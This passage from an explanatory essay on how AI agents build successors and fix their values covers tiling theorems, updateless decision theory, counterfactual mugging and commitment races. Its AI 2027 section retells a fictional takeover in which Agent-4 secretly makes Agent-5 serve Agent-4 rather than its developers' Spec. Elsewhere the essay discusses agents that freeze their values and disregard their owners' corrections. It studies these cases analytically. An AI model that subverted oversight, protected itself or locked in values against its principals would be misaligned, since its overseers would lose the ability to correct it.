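Demski and colleagues instead define trust by whether one agent would prefer to modify another if given the chance. If it would not, it trusts the other agent. Trust in this sense depends on which modifications are available, and establishing it requires only a comparison of expected utilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any agent would trust its successor. Demski and colleagues present such results for agents that maximize expected utility, and describe them as preliminary mathematical sketches.

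Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent follows the policy that its starting beliefs judge best, even after it has learned more. These starting beliefs are its prior. Suppose that a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that already knows the coin landed heads gains nothing by paying. Before the flip, however, the policy of paying was worth

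$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100) - \tfrac{1}{2}(10) = 45 \text{ dollars}$$

on average, so the updateless agent pays. Its later self does what its earlier self would have wanted, and the earlier self has less reason to tie the later one's hands.

UDT has two versions. UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy, a list of responses to everything it might observe, in one calculation:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi)$$

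Here p is the prior, u is the utility function and π* is the agent's own policy. UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation o separately, while it may still be uncertain how it will respond to others:

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a)$$

To compare policies that involve self-modification with policies that don't, Demski and colleagues define the effective policy, written eff(π). For example, the farm system's policy might be to rewrite itself in March so that it will spray when aphids appear. The effective policy replaces the rewrite with an action that looks identical from outside but changes nothing, and includes "spray when aphids appear" directly. This process repeats until no self-modifications are left. The effective policy produces the same outward behavior as the original.

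The fairness assumption is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility, so utility depends on what the agent does, not on how it came to do it. Holtman's Bribal Cat breaks this assumption because it rewards the agent for deleting part of its reward function. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable, since an environment could otherwise punish agents just for staying as they are.

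For UDT 1.1, the proof now takes only a few lines. Let πₘ be any policy that involves self-modification. Its effective policy has no modifications left to remove, so the effective policy of eff(πₘ) is eff(πₘ) itself. By fairness,

$$\mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi_m) = \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \mathrm{eff}(\pi_m)\big)$$

For every self-modifying policy, there is thus an equally good policy without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to change itself, though it may be indifferent between the two.

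Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because an agent that settles its whole policy in one calculation leaves no later decisions to trust. Such an agent also violates the Vingean principle, since it knows in advance how it will respond to everything. Agents with limited computing power have to do some of their thinking as situations arise.

### What Theorem 3 assumes

UDT 1.0 comes closer to this, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent using it must choose between a red and a green button on two occasions. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If its prior assigns probability q to choosing red on the other occasion, the expected payoff is $5q for red and $10(1 − q) for green. It therefore chooses red whenever q is above two thirds, even though choosing green both times would earn twice as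 much as choosing red both times. This gives the agent a reason to modify itself to be more like UDT 1.1.

Demski and colleagues' Theorem 2 assumes that the agent never falls into such traps. They reject it as an explanation of trust because the agent then trusts itself based on an unjustified assumption that its decisions are good. Theorem 3 instead makes assumptions about how the agent reasons about its own choices. In the farm example, the system could modify itself in March so that it will spray when aphids appear. The table shows what the theorem requires.

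| Assumption | What it means for the farm system |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | The rewrite changes the response to one other observation, the aphids, and cannot force a further rewrite. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Rewriting itself to spray is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so in March and then spraying anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The system expects at least the value of the best pair of responses, one for March and one for the aphids, when it knows only that its aphid response will come from the best pair. |
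| Action Coordination | The system is certain that the aphid response that looks best on its own is also the one in the best pair. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The system is certain that it will choose the aphid response with the highest expected utility, but need not know which one that is. |

Suppose that the rewrite is worth 0.6 and that the best available pair of responses, leaving itself alone in March and releasing ladybirds in summer, is worth 0.8. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the rewrite is worth no more than some pair of ordinary responses, so it can't exceed 0.8. Faith in Joint Argmax then allows the system to expect at least 0.8 from an aphid response that it knows only as "the one in the best pair". Action Coordination identifies this response with whichever one UDT 1.0 would choose on its own. Since the system is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, it can expect at least 0.8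 if it doesn't rewrite itself. The same steps work for any numbers and any permitted rewrite:

$$\mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \text{modify}) \ \le\ \max_{a,\,a'} \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid a, a') \ \le\ \max_{a} \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid a)$$

In this formula, a is an action in March that involves no self-modification, and a′ is a response to the aphids. The system never has to predict that it will choose ladybirds, so this result fits the Vingean principle better than the UDT 1.1 result does.

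### How much the theorem establishes

Demski and colleagues describe the limits on self-modification as severe. The theorem covers a rewrite of one response, but a successor may differ from its parent in almost everything it does. They expect to loosen this restriction but not remove it, because an agent that learns from experience can never finish observing the consequences of a permanent change to itself. Their formal model also requires every modification to be certain to work.

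Another weakness of the proof is that it requires the agent to know a lot about its own mind. The proof puts expectations inside other expectations, so the agent's beliefs must include accurate beliefs about those same beliefs. A framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues allows this without contradiction, but no real computer could carry out its calculations.

Faith in Joint Argmax may be the most doubtful assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Deep Blue's programmers had grounds to expect good moves, but they could not have put an exact value on each. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle", because the agent can be ignorant of what it will choose later but must know how good that choice will be.

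Demski and colleagues suggest that a realistic theorem would need a theory of agents that have not yet worked out everything their beliefs imply. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, provides a starting point. But the group has no satisfactory version of updateless decision theory for such agents, whose starting beliefs can be almost arbitrary.

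*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a self-published manuscript, tries to weaken the Faith in Joint Argmax assumption. It allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by up to some amount ε, and finds that this error doesn't grow through the proof, so the agent may prefer a self-modification by at most ε. Under further conditions, if the agent keeps learning from its rewards, its average error over time tends to zero.

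A further condition is that the agent's choice on one occasion should not affect what it expects to choose on another. The manuscript gives an example in which option A beats option B whatever the agent does later, by 0.9 to 0.8 if it later does well and by 0.2 to 0.1 if it later does badly. If the agent believes that it will do badly after A and well after B, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, and it picks the worse option. According to the manuscript, the condition can be dropped if the agent settles for a weaker standard than the best possible choice, or if it is required to explore its environment.

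An average error that tends to zero is also a weak guarantee for an agent choosing a successor. The agent could make one serious mistake in its first ten choices, another in the next hundred and another in the next thousand, and its average error would still tend to zero. If one of those mistakes is a bad choice of successor, the agent may no longer exist to learn from it. Nobody appears to have independently reviewed the manuscript's proofs, so Theorem 3 remains the firmer result despite its stronger assumptions.

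### Trust in whatever goal the parent has

All these results take the parent's goal as given. In the proof-based model, G can stand for any goal, and in Demski and colleagues' theorems the same utility function u appears on both sides of every comparison.

Demski and colleagues say that results about trust between AI systems help preserve desirable safety properties. To find out which properties are desirable, they ask a different question, which is when humans can justifiably trust an AI system. The farm system could therefore meet every condition of Theorem 3 in the spring and be right to trust its later self to pursue its present goal, even though that later self will let the trout die.

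## How the moment of building a successor fixes its values

An agent that trusts a successor's design still has to choose what the successor will want. It chooses at some time t, with the beliefs Pₜ and the utility function Uₜ that it has then. Let e stand for anything the successor might learn afterward, and s(e) for what a successor s would do after learning it. The agent builds the successor with the highest expected utility:

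$$s^* = \arg\max_s \sum_e P_t(e)\, U_t\big(s(e), e\big)$$

When the parent builds a successor, it also chooses the successor's response, s(e), to later evidence e. The parent makes that response depend on a piece of evidence only if doing so raises the score under Uₜ. If the farm system values harvests, it will build a successor that reacts to a new wheat disease. It has no reason to build one that reacts to the owners' grief over the trout, unless Uₜ already gives some weight to trout or to the owners' wishes.

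The successor may learn far more than its parent knew and plan much better, but it will use what it learns for the purposes its parent had at t.

### A decision rule with a date in it

When an agent rewrites itself can also affect its decision rule. This happens when an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) rewrites itself for Newcomb's problem. Decision theorists call the resulting agent "son of CDT", and use "son of X" for the agent that any X would turn itself into.

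Suppose the agent can rewrite itself at seven o'clock and will choose between the boxes at nine. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives a version of the problem in which the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases. If the predictor will read the agent's code at eight, the rewrite helps cause the prediction. A successor that takes only the closed box can then expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while one that takes both boxes can expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore writes a successor that takes only the closed box.

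Now suppose the predictor read the old code at six. Let q be the probability that the closed box is full. Taking that box alone is worth $1,000,000q on average, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The agent reasons causally that nothing it writes at seven can change q, so it adds an exception to its successor's code that makes the successor take both boxes if the prediction dates from before seven. A predictor who foresaw the exception at six would usually leave the closed box empty, and the successor would average $11,000.

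In online discussions of this case, some participants doubted that a causal agent would write the exception. One argued that an agent that wants only paperclips would choose a successor without the exception, because that successor would win more money and make more paperclips. This argument would be right if switching on the successor made the predictor revise its earlier prediction, and the objector later admitted to having assumed that it did.

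The answer also depends on how precisely the parent can control its successor. If it can choose only between "always take one box" and "always take both", it may accept the one-box rule to do better with predictors it will meet later. If it can write a separate response for each situation, it has no reason to give up the extra $1,000. A commenter on *Can you control the past* agrees that the new decision rule will keep ignoring correlations from before the rewrite, but questions how well anyone understands son of CDT. Knowing how an agent decides today does not make it easy to predict what it would turn itself into.

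*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game in which timing makes a similar difference. Two identical agents each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Someone who writes the program before it is copied should make it cooperate, because both copies will then get 2 points instead of 1. But someone who can change one of the agents after the copying should make it defect, because if the other agent cooperates with probability p, defecting earns 2p + 1 on average and cooperating earns 2p.

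Ignoring what happened before the rewrite can be expensive. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and an agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher can predict the agent from its source code and releases the virus only when sure that the agent will pay, so an agent that would refuse never faces the threat. A causal agent pays, because once the virus is out, losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. It could protect itself from future blackmailers by building a successor that refuses. But in a variant called retro blackmail, the researcher has read the original code before the agent builds a successor, and both the causal agent and any successor it would build still pay.

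An AI system's programmers are the people most likely to have studied its code before it could rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein mention programmers who can predict with 90% accuracy whether their system will cooperate with them. If the programmers made their predictions before the rewrite, son of CDT would treat them as facts that its choices cannot affect.

According to Arbital, every agent that son of CDT creates will care whether a predictor's knowledge dates from before or after the first rewrite. Suppose the first rewrite took place on Monday and son of CDT builds another agent on Friday. It will give the new agent Monday's date, because moving the date to Friday would give up the benefit of responding well to predictions people made during the week, and moving it back to Sunday would gain nothing by son of CDT's own standard.

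### From decision rules to values

A participant in one of these discussions described the construction as an attempt to preserve values. An agent that expects certain observations can change itself beforehand so that it still pursues its present values afterward. Son of CDT takes one box for this reason. The participant objected that the resulting values are still wrong because they ignore counterfactuals (ways things could have gone but didn't) outside the future of the self-modification.

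Suppose an agent is asked to pay $10 if a coin lands heads, and receives $100 on tails only if it would have paid on heads. A causal agent that rewrites itself before the flip will build a successor that pays, because a policy of paying still makes money on average. If it can't rewrite itself until after it sees heads, it will build a successor that refuses, because paying would then lose $10 for certain and the agent no longer counts the possibility of tails. The parent wants as much money as possible in both cases, but the two successors will act differently for as long as their decision rules last.

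The participant concluded that preserving values is not enough, because someone has to formulate them properly first. The same applies to a utility function that leaves out the trout. The causal agent neglects past predictions because of how it reasons, and more evidence would not change that, whereas the farm system lacks information that the owners could have given it by August.

Another participant asked why this should worry people, since if they trust an agent's decisions, they should also trust its decision to replace itself, and if they don't, they are in trouble anyway. That is reasonable if their trust is complete, but people often trust a system because they can see what it did today and correct it tomorrow. The family might sensibly let the farm system plan the spring sowing but not choose its own replacement. A bad sowing would ruin one season, but the system would still take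 account of their complaints afterwards, which a replacement might not do.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much depends on what the parent values at t. Suppose the farm system has two hypotheses about what the owners want. V1 is a large, cheap harvest, and V2 is a healthy stream. The system gives V1 a probability, or credence, of 0.6 and V2 0.4. It can spray every field, spray a little or stop spraying. The scores are invented.

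| Plan | Score by V1 | Score by V2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: spray every field | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| B: stop spraying | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| C: spray a little | 65 | 65 | 65 |

A successor frozen on V1 will carry out plan A, which is worth 60. One frozen on the weighted mixture of V1 and V2 will carry out plan C, which is worth 65.

A third successor would first ask the owners, whose answer identifies the right hypothesis 90% of the time. If they favor V1, the credence in V1 rises to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93, and plan A is now worth 93. If they favor V2, the credence in V2 rises to 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86, and plan B is worth 86. Either plan beats C, so the successor follows the answer. Its expected score is

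$$0.6 \times 0.9 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 0.9 \times 100 = 90$$

A parent that wants to do what the owners want will therefore build the learner.

Now suppose that the parent has come to value V1 for its own sake. It still thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the owners want V2, but this no longer affects what it wants. The probability that their answer will favor V1 is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

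The learner would carry out plan A with probability 0.58 and plan B otherwise, so it scores 58 when judged by V1. The successor frozen on V1 scores 100, so this parent freezes its values.

A parent could also take the mixture itself, 0.6 × V1 + 0.4 × V2, as its goal, whatever the owners turn out to want. Plan A is then always worth 60 and plan B is always worth 40. The learner is worth 0.58 × 60 + 0.42 × 40 = 51.6, less than the 65 available from plan C.

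| What the parent wants | Successor frozen on V1 | Successor frozen on the mixture | Learner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever of V1 and V2 is right | 60 | 65 | 90 | Learner |
| V1 | 100 | 65 | 58 | Frozen on V1 |
| The mixture | 60 | 65 | 51.6 | Frozen on the mixture |

All three parents have the same beliefs about the owners and the same decision rule, and each prefers a successor that shares its own attitude. The parent that wants V1 would even choose the frozen compromise over the learner, because the compromise is sure to bring in a fair harvest.

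Suppose the agent builds the successor with its values fixed as V1. By August the trout are dead, the owners are furious and the credence in V1 has fallen to 0.1. Judged by what the owners probably want, plan A is now worth 10 and plan B is worth 90, so a fresh choice would be plan B. The successor may be 90% sure that the owners care most about the stream, but it keeps spraying because plan A still scores 100 by V1.

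The successor frozen on the mixture would still be carrying out plan C, worth 65. At time t, a parent that cared about being right would have rated the two frozen successors only 5 points apart. By August they differ by 55 points. If such a parent can't build a learner, it has reason to choose the compromise, although it can't tell at t how much the choice will matter.

If a successor asks the owners once and then stops listening, its values still become fixed, just at a later date. There is a 10% chance that the answer was wrong, and the successor will not change its plan if the owners object afterward.

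### Four things a parent can pass on

The parent can pass on its best guess about what to value, a weighted mixture of guesses, a rule for learning which guess is right, or a pointer to somebody else's judgment. These options leave different amounts of work for the successor to finish, but each fixes something about the successor's values.

| What the successor receives | What it can revise | What stays fixed |
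|---|---|---|
| A best guess | Its factual beliefs and plans | The goal |
| A weighted mixture | Its factual beliefs and plans, including how it balances the goals in practice | The goals and their weights |
| A learning rule with a fixed list of hypotheses | The probability of each hypothesis | The list, and what counts as evidence |
| A pointer to someone's continuing judgment | What it values in particular | Whose judgment counts, and how to find out what it is |

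A best guess is the simplest option to specify and the easiest for other people to check. It suits a parent that is right about what matters. The August case shows what happens when the parent is wrong about that.

The mixture gives some protection against a wrong guess, and a successor with mixed values can still respond to new options. If it discovers that ladybirds would score 80 by both V1 and V2, it will use them. But it has no reason to find out which value is right. Suppose that asking the owners lowers the score by 5 points. The mixture successor would carry out plan C whatever they answered, so it wouldn't ask, because asking would leave it with 60 instead of 65. A successor uncertain between V1 and V2 would ask, because it expects to score 85 even after losing the 5 points.

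A mixture also preserves whatever credences the parent happened to have at t. If the farm system had built its successor when its credence in V1 was 0.7, plan A would have been worth 70 and beaten the compromise. Given these three plans, that successor would behave exactly like one frozen on V1.

A learning rule removes this dependence on one week's credences, provided the truth is on the list. Suppose the owners actually want V3, which is to stop farming and let the fields return to wetland, and the parent never considered it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of V3 after evidence e is

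$$P(V_3 \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid V_3)\,P(V_3)}{P(e)}$$

If P(V3) starts at zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. The successor will interpret each complaint as evidence for V1 or V2. If each complaint is three times as likely under V2 as under V1, five complaints raise the odds in favor of V2 from 2:3 to 162:1, and the successor becomes more than 99% sure of a value that the owners don't hold.

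The parent could reserve some probability for "none of these", but it would then have to specify what the successor should do if that option became likely. It must also decide what counts as evidence, and the successor may have an incentive to influence the evidence it receives.

A pointer to whatever the owners judge best avoids the list, because the successor can learn about V3 when the owners tell it, even if the parent never thought of wetland. The parent still has to define the owners and their judgment. "The owners" might mean the couple who own the farm this spring, who could die, or whoever holds the deed, which could pass to someone who acquired it by fraud. "Their judgment" could mean what they say when angry or what they would say after a month's thought. A successor that follows the wrong definition has no more reason to correct it than the frozen successor had to abandon V1.

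The participant who raised the problem of counterfactuals also proposed that different versions of an agent should share a fixed definition of their values but be free to make decisions differently. The definition would have to guide agents in circumstances very unlike those in which it was written, including agents that don't yet know the physical laws of their world. It would also have to keep them concerned with situations other than their own. The participant thought each requirement was fairly easy to meet alone but did not know how to meet them together.

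### Agent-4 and its successor

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe one of many possible futures, in which an AI system passes on a pointer because it hasn't worked out its own values. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published the story, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

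In the AI 2027 ending where development continues at full speed, the fictional company OpenBrain relies on Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any human, to build Agent-5. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the Spec, its written statement of the goals and rules its systems should obey. Agent-4's goal is for Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead. With 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, Agent-4 learns how to control Agent-5's goals.

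What Agent-4 itself wants is less clear. Its training left it with many conflicting habits and drives, and it can't tell which are its real goals and which are urges it would reject or just means to other ends. According to *AI 2027*, it "decides to punt on most of these questions" and gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, so that Agent-4 can go on growing and flourishing in whatever ways it wants.

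Agent-4 has solved the technical part of succession before the philosophical part. It could have listed its strongest drives and told Agent-5 to satisfy them, but that would have fixed its best guess about its own goals. The pointer gives Agent-5 a goal that differs from Agent-4's own goals, and Agent-4 can keep thinking about what those are while Agent-5 protects it.

The design still makes Agent-4 the one whose wishes count and gives the Spec no weight. It also commits Agent-5 to gathering power and resources and removing threats, because Agent-4 expects these to be useful whatever Agent-4 decides it wants. If Agent-4 later concluded that it should not take power from humans, Agent-5 might already have taken that power on its behalf.

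In the story, Agent-5 and a rival Chinese system agree in 2029 to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted values of both. Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030. By 2035 it has turned the Earth's surface into Agent-4's idea of utopia, full of laboratories and datacenters. Engineered humanlike creatures sit in office-like surroundings and approve of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. So drives that Agent-4 acquired in training still shape the world two successors later. The pointer left Agent-4 free to give them up, but the story has no episode in which it does.

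A scenario can't show that a real system would make these choices, and Kokotajlo and colleagues stress how uncertain they are about the goals such systems would have. But this scenario does illustrate a limit of pointers. Agent-5's design keeps only Agent-4's values open to revision. The people in the story would have had the same protection only if Agent-5 had referred to their judgment.

### Would a rational agent always keep learning?

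One could object that a rational agent would never freeze its values, because free information can't make its choices worse on average. For an agent that is uncertain which of several values v is right, this is a theorem:

$$\max_a \sum_v P(v)\,v(a)\ \le\ \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_v P(v \mid e)\,v(a)$$

The left side is the value of choosing an action a now. The right side is the average value of choosing after learning e. The right side can't be smaller, because the agent could always ignore e and act as it would have without it. In the farm example the two sides are 65 and 90. An agent of this kind will build a learner if learning loses it no points. It will also give up some points to learn, but if asking the owners lost it more than 25, it would do better to settle for plan C.

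The theorem does not help with an agent that wants V1. If v(a) is replaced with V1(a), both sides equal 100, because the owners' wishes don't affect plan A's score under V1. By this calculation, the agent neither gains nor loses by learning those wishes. It loses only if it builds a successor that acts on those wishes, since that successor will sometimes choose plan B. The owners' answer might even be useful to the agent, because it would help predict when they will try to stop the spraying.

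Both agents reason correctly and maximize expected utility with the same information about the owners. They disagree because one treats V1 as a hypothesis and the other treats it as the goal. Telling the second agent that V1 might be wrong will not make it reconsider unless it already cares about some standard by which V1 could be wrong, such as what the owners want.

Even the agent that keeps learning treats its goal of satisfying the owners as settled. That goal is why it is uncertain whether to favor harvests or trout. If someone offers it a successor that might come to care about the neighbors downstream as much as about the owners, it will judge the successor by how well it serves the owners, and will refuse it unless they would approve.

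## How an agent can be bound by its early beliefs

When a causal agent rewrites itself, its new decision rule still depends on the date of the rewrite. An updateless agent doesn't need to rewrite itself, because it already does what its starting beliefs would have recommended. Its decisions therefore depend on an even earlier date, when it held those starting beliefs.

### Paying after the coin has landed

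The standard case is counterfactual mugging. A predictor asks an agent for $10 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) presented the game with stakes of $100 and $10,000, so a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average. An agent that knew about the game in advance could bind itself to paying, for instance by signing a contract that would cost it $1,000 if it refused. Nesov's agent, however, hears about the game only after losing the coin toss.

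After the flip, a causal agent refuses to pay. So does an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which treats its choice as evidence about the world and picks the action that would be the best news. Yet both would have agreed to pay beforehand. The reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that this inconsistency gives an AI system an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

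Some philosophers blame such losses on the agent's circumstances. They claim that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only when agents cannot bind themselves. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2009) examines this claim and suggests rejecting it. An agent that can rewrite its code can bind itself, but only for games it foresees.

The updateless agent pays because the policy of paying has an expected value of $45 under its prior. It already keeps every promise it would have wanted to make, so under the assumptions of Demski and colleagues' theorems, it does not want to rewrite itself.

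The agent still takes account of what it sees, because its policy contains a response to each possible observation and the best response usually varies from one observation to another. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where Wei Dai first described the theory, an agent watches someone draw balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Before each draw it states the probability of red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the color drawn. The best policy by its prior is to answer 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, which are the same answers an updating agent would give.

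The drawback is that the agent still compares policies using the probabilities in its prior. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second predictor that rewards agents that would refuse to pay the first. Suppose it gives $100 to any agent that would refuse even when certain that no second predictor exists. If the prior gives probability r to a world with the second predictor and 1 − r to a world with the first, paying is worth $45(1 − r) on average and refusing $100r. The agent should pay only if r is below 9/29, or about 0.31.

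Suppose r is 0.4 in the agent's prior, and the agent learns before the flip that there is no second predictor. A causal agent with the same knowledge would commit to paying, which would gain it $45 on average. The updateless agent refuses, because by its prior paying is worth $27 and refusing is worth $40. It will keep acting on that 0.4 even if it was a careless first guess.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a critical essay, mainly objects that updateless agents stay bound by their early beliefs. Ordinary agents that start from different but reasonable priors tend to agree once they have seen enough evidence, but updatelessness removes that protection. Supporters of the theory also disagree about how early a standpoint the agent should choose from. The strictest version uses a standpoint from before the agent existed, since other agents may have reasoned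 about its code when deciding whether to build it. That standpoint includes no knowledge of the universe beyond what pure reasoning can provide.

### When an updateless agent acts as if it had updated

The damage is limited because in many situations an updateless agent behaves as though it had updated. Demski and colleagues use a variant of the mugging to show when this happens. In this version, the coin is biased, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches several demonstration flips before the one that counts.

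In Version A, the predictor considers what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same demonstration flips. Let p be the probability of heads in the light of those flips. A policy of paying after them is worth

$$-10p + 100(1-p)$$

This is positive if 100 is greater than 110p, so the agent pays when p is below 10/11 and refuses when p is above it. If every demonstration flip lands heads, p is (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n flips. The agent therefore pays after eight heads, when p is 9/10, is indifferent after nine, and refuses after ten, when p is 11/12.

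In Version B, the predictor works out the total probability that the agent would pay, counting all the demonstrations it might have seen, and gives it the $100 with that probability. Paying after ten heads now also helps the agent in worlds where the demonstration went differently. Suppose a given run of flips has prior probability q. A policy of paying after that run raises the chance of the reward by q whenever the final flip lands tails, which by the prior happens half the time. The policy gains 50q and costs 10pq, for a net value of

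$$q\,(50 - 10p)$$

Since p cannot exceed 1, this is at least 40q. The agent pays after every run, and the demonstration makes no difference.

Demski and colleagues generalize from this by splitting expected utility into branches, one for each observation o:

$$\mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \varphi) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid \varphi)\,\mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \varphi, o)$$

Here φ states that the agent responds in a certain way to one observation. If φ has almost no effect on the probabilities of the branches or on the value of the other branches, the agent can consider its own branch alone, as if it had updated. But the agent checks these conditions with its prior, so a bad prior can imply a connection that does not exist.

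Suppose the farm system is updateless and started out uncertain about what the owners want. If nothing else depends on how it handles complaints, it will respond to their grief over the trout as an ordinary learner would. But suppose that in spring it thought a rival farmer would forge complaints if complaints could change its plans. Ignoring all complaints might then be the best policy according to its prior. If so, it would ignore the owners' real complaints in August, even if it had since learned that the rival never planned to forge any.

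### Committing before thinking

So far the agent has been able to work out everything its prior implies. A real agent can learn many of these implications only by computing them. The mugging game could use one of them in place of the coin, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even. To keep the benefit of paying, the agent would have to choose its policy using the beliefs it held before it computed the digit. Demski and colleagues call such a prior "terrible" because the agent has not yet had time to think.

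Logical updatelessness, one proposal for handling this, gives the updateless part of the agent a small, fixed amount of computation. The early agent uses it to choose a program to run once it has more resources. Any result the early agent can't reach on its own counts as an observation, and the program determines how the agent responds to it.

On this account, an agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself naturally becomes updateless. While it is still weak, it chooses the program its stronger self will run, so the later agent is its "son" in the same sense as son of CDT. The farm system is in this position when it writes its replacement in spring.

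Someone has to decide how long the early agent thinks before it chooses. If it thinks too little, its estimates of mathematical facts are mostly noise, and it may pick a terrible program. If it thinks too long, it responds to facts it would have done better to ignore, such as what a rival has committed to demand. If several developers are building such systems, each has a reason to allow less thinking time than would otherwise be best, so that its system commits first and the others have to adapt. One suggestion is to make the thinking time an adjustable setting and prove that the agent does well on distant problems if the setting is high enough. Its proposer conceded that this would help people analyze a solution but would not provide one.

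Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes the resulting competition and credits Scott Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Abram Demski with earlier accounts of it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same. Kokotajlo explains that an agent is first if it commits before it learns of the other's commitment, regardless of clock time, and that it can learn of that commitment just by thinking about the other agent. He compares going updateless to making many commitments at once.

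In his main example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts as bullying any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Both are respectable ideas of fairness, but they can recommend different splits. When the systems meet many years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

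A critic might say that any system clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that systems have a motive to commit before they are that clever. Another objection is that people rarely ruin themselves this way, but unlike people, a program can make a lifelong commitment at will by altering its code. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad he had been unable to bind himself. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

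Attempts to dismiss the problem have not gone well so far. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent system could resist pressure from a rival by committing before simulating the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, though he still thought his proposal might keep small disagreements from escalating.

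Waiting also carries risks. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) studies commitments that would make conflict less damaging. One of them leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in completely to the others' demands. The agenda warns that an agent that commits too late might lose the chance to use such an arrangement.

### From early beliefs to early values

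These arguments assume that the agent's utility function is given from the start, which isn't true of an agent that is still learning its values. One participant in an online discussion found it suspicious that a later version of the theory returns to an earlier state of belief but keeps the agent's present utility function. An agent that goes back to what it believed before it knew who or where it was could hardly know what it cared about.

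The participant first considered having the earlier agent choose a policy that covers every utility function it might later have. But the earlier agent would then have to weigh these functions against each other, and there is no standard way to do that. It might instead choose a rule for learning values along with its policy, but it would need some standard for choosing the rule. The participant concluded that the agent must go back to its earlier beliefs and also to its earlier preferences, including any about how its values should change.

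If that is right, an updateless agent can freeze its values without building a successor. Suppose that in spring the farm system wanted cheap harvests and also wanted its values to follow the owners' complaints. If the owners then complain about the trout, it will care about the trout in August, because its spring preferences endorse the change. If it wanted only cheap harvests in spring, it will keep pursuing them in August, even if the complaints have given it a concern for the trout that it would otherwise act on.

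Other participants disputed the extension. One pointed out that early work on updateless agents assumed unchanging preferences, separate from knowledge. Returning to an earlier state was a way to preserve those preferences, so any later change in the utility function would be a bug. Another thought the theory could stay as it was if the agent treated information about its values as another kind of observation. But he doubted that this described real agents, which form their values gradually, along with the concepts they use to state them. The first participant replied that an agent can't observe its values directly, so it still needs a rule for inferring them. In each version, something stays fixed from the start, whether the utility function, the learning rule or the preferences that selected the rule.

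The discussion also raised whether an agent should make sacrifices for values it might have had. Suppose an agent wants paperclips but lives in a world where lollipops are easier to make. A lollipop maximizer tells it that, before knowing which was easier, it committed to giving everything to paperclip maximizers if paperclips were easier, provided they would do the same for it if lollipops were. The participant who proposed the extension thought that an updateless agent should hand over its resources. The participant who doubted the extension thought such deals suggest that maximizing expected value from a prior leaves out something people care about, perhaps robustness against strange beliefs.

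### Revising the prior

A less drastic repair lets the agent revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had previously missed. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) develops this idea with a game of chicken in which the other driver, the predictor, moves first and foresees how Alice will respond. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will dare (keep driving straight). A crazy predictor always dares. The following invented payoffs show the value of each of Alice's policies for responding to a predictor that dares.

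| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 1 | −10 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 |

If c is the prior probability of a crazy predictor, daring is worth 1 − 11c and swerving is worth −1. Daring is better when c is below 2/11, or about 0.18.
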